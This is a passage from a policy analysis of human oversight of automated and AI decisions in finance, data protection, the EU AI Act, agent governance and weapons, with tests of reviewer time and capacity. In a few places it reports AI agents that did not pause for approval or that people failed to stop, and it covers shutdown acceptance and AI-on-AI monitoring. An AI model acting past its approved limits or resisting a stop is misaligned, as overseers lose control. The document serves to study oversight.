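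ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This is a serious problem for a system of named approval. If a model retrains itself every night, no single change may look big enough to need a new authorisation, yet after six months the model could behave quite differently from the one somebody approved. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider testing again. But ESMA noted when it published the briefing on 26 February 2026 that the document is not binding.

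ESMA's briefing is firmer about suppliers, stating that a firm that outsources its trading algorithms should be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent or help. The White House memorandum on military AI also addresses dependence on suppliers, but it aims to prevent a supplier from switching a system off.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) puts more emphasis on individual managers. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises the examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published on 19 October. The FCA proposed no new rules, but it expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas. It also wants firms to maintain meaningful human oversight and not treat it as a box-ticking exercise. It found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them, so when risks emerged,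 staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them.

The FCA added guidance on AI agents in November. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms and their senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether they build or buy a system. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. The FCA also wants firms to consider whether to accept a payment at all when a customer's AI agent has instructed it.

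Most agents in British finance do not seem to have that much freedom yet. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey on AI, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July, expects firms to give AI more autonomy by 2030. It covers retail finance but not wholesale trading. Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) lists the review's five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, the AI prepares an action and a person signs off on the key steps. At the fifth, the AI carries out approved actions while a person monitors. American targeting doctrine also envisages this change from sign-off to monitoring.

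FINRA comes closest to suggesting that a person should approve individual actions. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, lists among the risks of AI agents that they may act without human validation and approval, or beyond the authority the user intended. It suggests that brokers consider tracking and restricting what agents do, and consider where to put a human in the loop. FINRA leaves that choice to the firm. A broker might, for instance, let an agent draft messages to clients but require approval before it sends them.

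The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk and require each institution to keep an inventory of where it uses AI. Institutions would rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and match their controls, including human oversight, to the rating. The reliance rating is useful because it can identify a tool that only makes recommendations but that staff almost always follow.

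### When the decision is about a person

A trading firm usually loses money when its algorithm goes wrong, so it has some reason of its own to supervise the algorithm well. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan may never find out, and the applicant suffers most of the harm. That is a good reason to give applicants rights as well as imposing duties on banks.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a solely automated decision only if it has legal or similarly significant effects on somebody. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. According to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, organisations may make such decisions only when a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person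 obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Restrictions are tighter for sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22 therefore allows a lender that qualifies under one of the three cases to refuse applications automatically, at any speed, as long as somebody properly reconsiders the refusals that applicants contest. This is much more practical than reviewing every application, but it protects only people who know that a computer refused them and have the energy to object.

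Article 22 stops applying once a person takes part in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to exaggerate that person's role. The EU's highest court limited their scope for doing so in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had scored a loan applicant, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if the lender signs the refusal.

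According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities test whether human involvement is meaningful and whether the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome. DLA Piper adds that reviewers can come to accept decisions routinely if they have to justify disagreeing but not agreeing.

Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, proposes three more concrete tests. First, the reviewer must be able to reach a different outcome, and do so often enough to prove the possibility is real. Second, the reviewer must see why the system flagged this particular person. Third, the reviewer must have the time, training and standing to disagree. The frequency requirement is questionable, because a good reviewer of a very accurate system would rarely need to overturn a decision. The rest is close to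 the definition of meaningful oversight used in the sections above.

Regulators do enforce Article 22. Hennis describes how the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that it had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and failed to tell drivers about them. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud, and permanently deactivated some when customer ratings stayed low. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. Hennis adds that the organisation making the decision is responsible for human review, so an employer that buys such software can't leave the review to the supplier.

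Some organisations don't realise they are making automated decisions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the regulator concluded many employers using automated recruitment were probably rejecting or selecting people without meaningful human involvement.

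### The British argument about "meaningful"

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Computer Weekly reported, while the act was still a bill, that organisations would no longer need one of the three grounds for most solely automated decisions. They would instead have to let people make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision. Because British law now does less to prevent automated decisions, it depends more on the quality of the human review.

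Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed human oversight in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's statement that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. It also wants Parliament to strengthen the safeguards around automated decisions, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

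Independence in this sense is harder to achieve than authority. A loan officer may be free to overrule a score and still find it hard to see an applicant as a good risk after reading "high risk" on the screen. The lender could reveal the score only after the officer has formed a view, but then the officer has to do the whole assessment, and the software saves much less time. This might be feasible for a few hundred contested loans, but it would be impossible for card payments.

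Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. He cites Ben Green, who is more pessimistic. Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they often depend on abilities people do not reliably have, and that they can create false confidence in flawed systems. If Green is right, even an informed and independent reviewer may offer little protection, and improving the system or not using it may do more good than improving the review.

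The committee's recommendations are not law. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that the government was expected to reply by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed general law on human oversight, but it covers only "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not systems that detect financial fraud. ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not currently on the high-risk list either, although the list is reviewed annually. Article 14 therefore does not cover two of the fastest kinds of financial decision, fraud checks on instant payments and algorithmic trades.

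Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (McClune, 2026) also gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies.

The first paragraph requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through a suitable interface. A provider therefore can't sell a system that nobody could supervise and leave its customers to fix it.

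Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether from intended use or foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements, so a provider should not use oversight to make up for bad data or poor accuracy.

Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. For example, a lending system might come with a built-in way to put a refusal on hold and an instruction that a trained loan officer must check certain kinds of cases.

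Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- (b) stay aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

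Points (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows, and (d) and (e) concern what they can do. Point (d) is difficult to satisfy at machine speed. If a system acts within a second and its action cannot be reversed, the overseer can exercise that power only by deciding beforehand not to use the system in such cases. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow a provider to rely on (e) instead and let the overseer stop the system after the first few mistakes. It is not yet clear how far regulators and courts will accept that.

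Paragraph 5 is the only one that requires people to check individual results. If a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or another biometric feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The double check is not required in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 26 also requires the organisations that use high-risk systems, which the act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. DLA Piper rightly considers this important, because the deployer decides how long reviewers have for each case and whether their manager measures them by how many they finish. However, neither article sets a minimum review time.

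McClune fairly complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply with the requirement. The further complaint that nobody says how it will be enforced is overstated, since a company that breaks these rules will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Checkpoints for AI agents

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends that organisations first limit what an AI agent can access and do, and then define checkpoints at which it must wait for a person's approval. This is a compromise between requiring approval for every step, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and requiring it only for the final result, which might be too late to prevent damage.

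The framework suggests checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint. The framework also warns about automation bias, and advises organisations to make approval requests easy to understand and to audit whether the oversight works over time.

Leo XIV also singles out irreversible decisions, but he rules out entrusting them to machines, whereas the Singaporean framework lets an agent prepare one and wait for approval. This is feasible for payments because the ten-second limit on an instant transfer starts only when the payer's bank receives the order, so the customer's agent can wait an hour for approval before sending it. The checkpoint works because it comes before the fast part of the process. It would not help with an agent that has to react to an attack on a computer network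 in seconds, and a supervisor who faces forty checkpoints a day may well end up approving everything. The framework is voluntary, so organisations decide where to put the checkpoints.

Companies that build AI have also started to write their own rules. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

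The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports a related argument by Microsoft's chief executive. He says an advanced model is like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. The two positions support each other, but the code concerns how a model behaves when somebody tells it to stop. A company that took Nadella's comparison seriously would make sure it could cut off the model's access instead of relying on the model to comply, just as a bank does not rely on a rogue trader's cooperation.

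Nadella's principle requires less than a checkpoint, because the person supervises the system ("on the loop") instead of approving each decision before it takes effect ("in the loop"). The principle is also only an executive's opinion, and Microsoft can revise its draft code at any time.

The rules differ in what they make people oversee and in how binding they are:

| Rule or statement | What people oversee | Who oversees it | Legal force |
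|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | The system and its limits; a single order only if the firm wants to send it despite a block | A designated authoriser, the trader, independent risk staff and senior management | Binding EU law |
| FCA statements on AI | The system | Senior managers and trained oversight staff | Guidance on existing binding rules |
| FINRA's 2026 report | The system and its limits; some agent actions, as the firm chooses | The broker's staff | Guidance on existing binding rules |
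| MAS proposal | The system, according to its risk | The board, senior managers and staff | Proposed guidelines |
| GDPR Article 22 | Individual decisions, often only when somebody contests them | A person able to change the outcome | Binding EU law |
| AI Act Article 14 | The system and its outputs; every match in remote biometric identification, with exceptions | People the deployer assigns | Binding EU law, mostly from December 2027 |
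| Singapore's agent framework | The agent's limits, and decisions at checkpoints | People the organisation assigns | Voluntary |
| Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's argument | The system, including mid-task | An authorised person | None; a company draft and an opinion |

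## Working out whether a person has time to act

Article 14 of the AI Act, Directive 3000.09 and *Magnifica Humanitas* all depend on people having enough time to judge, but none of them specifies how much time is enough. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as including informed choices "within adequate timeframes", but they don't give a figure either. Whoever deploys a system therefore has to work out how much time its overseers need and whether they will get it. This takes two calculations, one for a single error and one for the whole day's workload.

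### The window test

The *intervention window* is the time between the first detectable sign of an error and the moment when nobody can undo its effect. A person can stop the error only if:

alert delay + time to understand + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < intervention window

Suppose a retailer's software starts sending refunds to the wrong customers. The retailer can cancel them until its bank collects the next batch, fifteen minutes after the first wrong refund shows up in the data. The monitoring software checks the totals every five minutes, so the alarm can come up to five minutes late, and the engineer on duty takes two minutes to notice it. Finding out what is wrong takes four minutes, deciding to halt all refunds takes one, and the halt itself takes another. The total is at most thirteen minutes, which leaves at least two to spare. At three in the morning, the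 engineer needs another ten minutes to wake up and find a laptop, and by then the bank has collected the refunds and the retailer can no longer cancel them.

Nuclear engineers already do this kind of sum. In 2012 guidance on fires in power stations, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, tells analysts to add up the delay before operators get a cue, the time they need to detect, diagnose and decide, and the time to carry out the action, including walking to the equipment and putting on protective gear. If the total exceeds the time available, analysts should either leave the action out of the safety calculation or assume it is certain to fail. Other industries would do well to copy this. A company that lists "operator intervenes" among its safeguards should get no credit for it if the operator could not act in time.

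An organisation can measure the alert delay and the stopping time on its own equipment by feeding the system a fake error and timing what happens. The alert delay includes any time the alarm spends waiting behind other alarms. The stopping time continues after somebody presses the stop button, because orders or messages already sent may still take effect.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents involving AI agents. In 42, somebody recognised the problem, but the attempt to stop the agent or hand over control failed. In 60, people had no timely chance to intervene. Some of these agents finished before anybody could reasonably react, while others did not pause for approval. A designer could have fixed the second problem by adding a pause, without needing anybody to react faster.

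### How long people take

The time to understand and the time to decide are harder to estimate because they depend on the person and the problem. Some of the best measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on these handovers, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Within studies, some drivers usually take much longer than the rest, so a designer who plans for the average will leave some people without enough time.

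A driver who has responded to a request to take over may not yet control the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.1 seconds on average to react and press a button, and a further 3.9 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button. Understanding the traffic can take longer. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* cites an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road. They needed 7 to 20 seconds before they could reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more before they could judge how fast other cars were going relative to their own.

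Some real cars give the driver far too little time to act. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars warned the driver only about half a second before drifting out of their lanes.

These figures are for a driver who is already in the seat and has one road to watch. An analyst who has to work out why a system has frozen 3,000 accounts will need far longer, so designers should treat the driving figures as a minimum.

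Time pressure also distorts the measurements. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another study it cites found that drivers understood their situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. An organisation that times its reviewers during a rush will therefore learn how quickly they can respond, but they may need much longer to do the job well.

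It also makes sense to add a buffer. Liang and colleagues compared the warning times that researchers recommended with drivers' actual takeover times, and found an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But they caution against giving much more warning than drivers need, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

### The capacity test

A reviewer may have plenty of time for one case but not for all the others that arrive the same day. The number of reviewers an organisation needs is:

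cases per day × minutes per case ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

If a system makes 50,000 decisions a day and flags 2% of them for a person, that person's team has 1,000 cases to review each day. At six minutes each, the cases take 100 hours. If a reviewer manages six productive hours a day, the organisation needs 17 reviewers. If one of them is ill, the others fall 40 cases behind that day.

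If managers halve the team and the number of flagged cases stays the same, each case gets three minutes instead of six. The same cut in time happens if somebody adjusts a threshold and the system starts flagging 4% of decisions. In both situations, the organisation could still truthfully claim that a person decides every flagged case. The two tests also interact, because a backlog adds to the alert delay. A case that needs six minutes of review but waits five hours for it will miss a four-hour window.

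In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the capacity test as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the total time available. Naito cites evidence from patent offices on what happens when reviewers get less time. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. Promotion may change examiners' behaviour in other ways, but their greater experience should have improved their work.

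Hiring helps only for a while if the workload keeps compounding. If the workload grows at a rate g each year and capacity is otherwise flat, multiplying the number of reviewers by k adds ln(k) ÷ ln(1 + g) years before they fall behind. At 30% growth, doubling the team from 17 to 34 gives about 2.6 extra years. Naito presents the model as an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions such as patent offices and courts, which cannot control how much people submit to them. A bank has more control over how many cases its own software creates, but companies can face a similar problem when AI makes their staff more productive. The Straits Times column mentions that Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The number of these changes can grow much faster than the number of senior engineers.

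### A second and a half

Some financial events are too short for anybody to interrupt. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) reports that a 2013 study by Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 sudden jumps in share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each one, the price moved by at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in at least ten consecutive steps in the same direction.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used a similar definition to study 100 heavily traded American shares. It counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Part of the increase came from a single day, 28 January 2021, which had 492 events during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back.

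The fastest driver in the button experiment took 1.95 seconds to react, so a mini flash crash would be over before a trader could understand it or respond. A person could still deal with the aftermath. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that fewer than 40% of prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades. But by then some people have already bought or sold at a bad price. The intervention window might last minutes or hours if the exchange can cancel those trades, but otherwise it is shorter than human reaction time.

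Braun and colleagues also found that in at least 60% of events, a single order caused the largest part of the price change. This counts against the popular idea that most such events come from fast algorithms triggering one another. It also suggests that a limit on order size, which a person can approve without time pressure, might prevent some of them.

### Ninety seconds

The strike scenario in The Cove gives a commander ninety seconds to authorise an attack. An earlier Cove article, *The 90-Second War*, attributes this figure to defence analysts' projections and notes that the Pentagon has not publicly validated it.

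If the commander does have ninety seconds, the lawyer's advice takes thirty of them and leaves sixty for everything else. An allied intelligence team has spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, 640 times as long as the commander has. The commander cannot recheck that work, but might have time to look at a live image or ask whether anything has changed since the team finished. They could perhaps notice a child walking into the area, but would probably not discover that the team had identified the wrong man. The time a person needs to understand the situation therefore depends on which error they are there to catch, so a designer has to specify that error before applying the test.

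The article suggests that the lawyer work through a script of five questions. Thirty seconds allows six seconds for each question and its answer. One of the questions is what the lawyer would ask if there were ten more seconds.

The scenario is reassuring in one respect, because nobody fires unless the commander approves the strike in time. But even a commander who finished every check might not have had the time for moral judgement that Leo XIV requires.

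*The 90-Second War* also calculates that people had under 48 seconds to review each target at the start of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, based on about 900 strikes in twelve hours. That is correct only if one person reviewed all the targets in turn. Twenty reviewers working at the same time would have had sixteen minutes for each target, and planners may have studied some targets long before the campaign began. The strike rate is a good reason to find out how many reviewers there were, but it cannot show how carefully they worked.

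### Hours to spare

When a decision can wait for hours, the window test is easy to pass, and the number of reviewers usually becomes the limit. If the organisation with 1,000 flagged cases can hold them all until the evening, each case has a window of several hours and needs only six minutes of review. But a team of eight can properly review only 480 cases in a day. The other 520 must wait, be released unread or be reviewed in a hurry.

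Courts face a similar problem with default judgments, which a claimant can win because the defendant never responded. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), court staff typically spend about four minutes on each case. These cases rarely need an answer within minutes, so the pace probably reflects workload more than urgency. In the study's simulation, participants had up to ten minutes per case, and the software marked any legal requirement they had not finished checking as satisfied. That setting may be fine in an experiment, but in a real court it would cause understaffed courts to enter judgments against people whose cases nobody had fully checked.

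### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about rushed approvals concerns Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the military was relying heavily on AI-generated target lists and approving them faster than normal verification would allow. The Cove's summary of the dispute gives the reported time as twenty seconds per recommendation.

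The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the published figures "baseless in fact".

The 20-second figure rests on anonymous testimony that the military rejects. However, a system's intended purpose does not show how long officers spent on each recommendation, and the military gives no figure of its own in the statements quoted by The Cove. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would settle much of the argument.

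The Cove rightly argues that an army needs a proper procedure whether its officers have 20 seconds or 200, but the difference still matters a great deal. An officer with 200 seconds might be able to check a recommendation against a separate piece of intelligence, while the traffic experiments suggest that after 20 seconds a person may only just have taken in the layout of a road.

### When there is not enough time

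An organisation that fails either test can slow the system down, move the human decision earlier, have another machine do the review, or decide not to deploy the system.

The most direct remedy is to slow the system down, though not every action has to wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that traces which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another, so that it can hold an irreversible action for a person while the agent continues with unrelated work. An agent organising a conference could wait for approval to pay for the venue and meanwhile draft the programme. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds that limit, the organisation must add a delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers, which would keep the time for each case from falling, for example from six minutes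 to three.

The main objection to slowing a system down is that delay can destroy the value of the service. A bank that held an instant transfer for an hour would break the ten-second rule, and operators cannot slow an incoming missile. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, whose main attraction is that they can work without supervision. Slowing down is therefore most promising where the organisation chose the pace itself.

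Moving the human decision earlier avoids the delay. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that if a competent reviewer needs longer than the decision allows, the action should go in an *action envelope* rather than an approval queue. An action envelope is a set of actions that a named person has approved in advance and that the system may take without further approval. The person can then spend a week considering an action that the system will take in a millisecond. As with the captain who switches on a ship's defences in advance, this works only where the person can predict what will come up.

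In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that AI systems now make millions of decisions per second in areas such as fraud detection and trading, and that supervising them one decision at a time is "a comforting fiction". In Kazim's view, human review can at best explain a machine-speed failure after the damage is done. Kazim wants independent AI systems to monitor the others, while people set the rules and thresholds and answer for the results. Kazim runs Holistic AI, a company that stands to gain if businesses accept this argument.

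The claim is right about card payments and 1.5-second price jumps, but it is too sweeping for AI in general. Many of the decisions that matter most to people, such as refusing a loan or stopping a benefit, can wait for a person to review them. The claim also exposes a weakness in the example of 50,000 decisions a day. The system releases 49,000 of them with no human review, and the reviewers have to trust that it flagged the right 1,000.

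Naito objects that if one fallible machine checks another, somebody must check the checker. Otherwise, a person who signs off on the checker's results is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. There may also be no agreed standard to check it against. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators used the same written criteria to mark where somebody should have interrupted a coding agent during a run of 56 actions. Their agreement on where to intervene was only 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three people and one run are thin evidence, but a designer who wants to automate such interruptions should first find out whether experts agree on when to interrupt.

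These objections are weaker when the check is simple. A program that blocks any order above €1 million, for example, is easy to test thoroughly before it goes live. The objections are much stronger when one AI model has to judge whether another has behaved sensibly in a new situation.

The remaining option is not to deploy the system, or at least not for the decisions that fail the tests. One reason to consider this, given in the Straits Times column, is that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. People who know that nobody is checking may at least take other precautions.

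The objection is that refusing to deploy can also do harm. A ship without automatic defences may sink, and a bank without automatic fraud checks will let more thieves through. A system that makes fewer mistakes than people do might be worth having even if its oversight is nominal. Naito replies that systems should be judged by their total number of serious failures. If a machine halves the error rate but the number of decisions triples, there are 50% more errors. This warning is useful, but the extra decisions may also do some good, so the results should be compared with what would have happened to the same people without the system. Without a fraud check, the result would often be a stolen payment. Without an automated decision to stop somebody's benefits, payments might only continue for a few more days while a person reads the file, so a shortage of staff to read it is a weak reason to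 automate the decision.

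## Setting limits before the system runs

The person who approves an action envelope must set the bounds of each permitted action and choose how long the approval lasts. Outside those bounds, the system must stop or refer the case to a person.

### What the approver has to decide

Suppose a bank wants its software to freeze accounts that show signs of fraud, and the head of fraud has to approve limits on what it can do. One limit is on the size of each action. The software might freeze personal accounts holding up to €20,000 but refer larger ones to an analyst.

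A limit on each action does not limit the total, so the envelope also needs a rate limit. If the bank has the 17 reviewers from the capacity test, who can check about 1,000 cases a day, the head of fraud might cap the software at 1,000 freezes a day. An hourly cap of 100 would also keep a faulty update from using up the day's allowance in a few seconds.

Place means whatever the system can reach. For a weapon this is an area on a map, and for the bank it might be a list of countries or account types. Duration applies to both the action and the approval. Each freeze could lapse after 24 hours unless a person renews it, and the approval could lapse after 90 days, so that somebody has to look at the results before extending it. The head of fraud must also choose which actions to allow, and might let the system freeze an account but not close it.

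Reversibility is hard to assess because reversing an action may not undo its consequences. Staff can lift an account freeze in a minute, but a customer whose rent payment bounced may still be in trouble with the landlord a month later. The approver should therefore ask whether anyone can undo the consequences, and how quickly, as well as whether the software can reverse the action. If nobody can undo the consequences, the action probably needs a checkpoint of the kind Singapore recommends.

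Finally, somebody has to control changes to the limits. This should not be a person who gains from loosening them, such as a manager whose bonus depends on low fraud losses.

### Limits on trading

RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to set limits in advance. Before an order reaches the market, the firm's systems must check it against a price collar (a range of acceptable prices), a maximum value and a maximum number of shares. The firm must also cap the number of messages it sends to the market and limit its market and credit risk, roughly what it could lose if prices moved or somebody failed to pay. After a strategy has run a set number of times, a throttle must disable it until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

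In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 imposes similar duties on brokers with access to an exchange. Their systems must reject orders that appear to be duplicates or that exceed limits on price or size. They must also reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold. Because that threshold applies to the running total, it can catch a thousand small orders that each pass the size check. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer cannot switch them off.

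Neither rule fixes the figures. Each firm chooses limits that suit its business, and a regulator may decide afterwards that it chose badly.

### Limits on weapons

The Department of Defense applies the same idea to weapons in Directive 3000.09. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

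Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the earlier version of the directive limited only time. Adding an area limit is an improvement, because a drone with only a two-hour limit could search anywhere it could reach in two hours. Scharre also points out that the new version weakened a requirement. The department's measures once had to "ensure" that weapons stayed within these limits, and now they have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

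Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for radar vehicles in a ten-kilometre square for two hours. With two minutes left, it finds one that would take five minutes to reach. The drone must break off or ask the operator, and if the enemy has jammed the radio link, it can only break off. A limit that works will sometimes lose the commander a target in this way, which gives the commander a reason to approve a larger square and a longer time on the next mission. The directive sets no maximum for either.

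The department also requires senior officials to review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those they reviewed. The waiver for urgent military need can remove that review, but it does not cover the general policy on time and area.

### Limits on cyber defence

A network defender may have only seconds to act. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes five criteria for deciding how much software may do by itself: the action's consequences, its reversibility, its urgency, whether anybody can verify it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. Under this approach, software should act at machine speed only where somebody can undo the action within a tolerable time.

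If a laptop suddenly starts encrypting its files, security software could disconnect it at once. If the alarm were false, an employee would lose some time, and a technician could reconnect the machine in a minute. Wiping the laptop by mistake could destroy a day's work, because the latest backup might be a day old. How much disruption is tolerable depends on who relies on the machine. Ten minutes offline is a nuisance for an accountant but could be dangerous for a hospital ward whose monitors use the same network.

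Limits set in advance can make a system's reactions predictable, which an attacker could exploit. An attacker who knows which signs make a hospital's security software disconnect a machine could fake those signs on the hospital's own servers, causing the software to disconnect them. A cap on how many machines the software may disconnect in an hour would help, but a real attack might spread to more machines than the cap allows.

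Requiring human approval for every action would waste much of what automated systems can do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, barred human help. The finalists' software found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those it found. On a live system, an approver might let software install its own patches as long as staff can restore the old version if a patch breaks something.

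### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order system accepted either a sum of money or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

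The trader could not override two limits at this stage. The system refused any order for a single company's shares that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, which stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. Most of the mistaken orders passed because they averaged only about $1.3 billion each, although the orders the trader meant to place would have averaged about $166,000.

The remaining limits only produced warnings. They applied to baskets above $100 million, single orders above $50 million, and orders for more than 30% of the shares normally traded in a day. The basket exceeded all of them. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, a single pop-up listed 711 alerts, 65 of them about absolute limits. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader did not scroll down, and chose "Override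 soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all". Another box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The trader had checked the size of the basket, but the field they used was wrong that morning. The index price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

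Citigroup's trading software rejected seven more orders because of missing data and closed markets. It then began selling the remaining $189 billion in small slices, on a schedule meant to last all day. Automatic controls suspended 242 of these orders, worth $163 billion, after they had begun to trade. Meanwhile, 284 alerts about large orders appeared on screen at a desk covering for absent colleagues, and nobody there escalated them.

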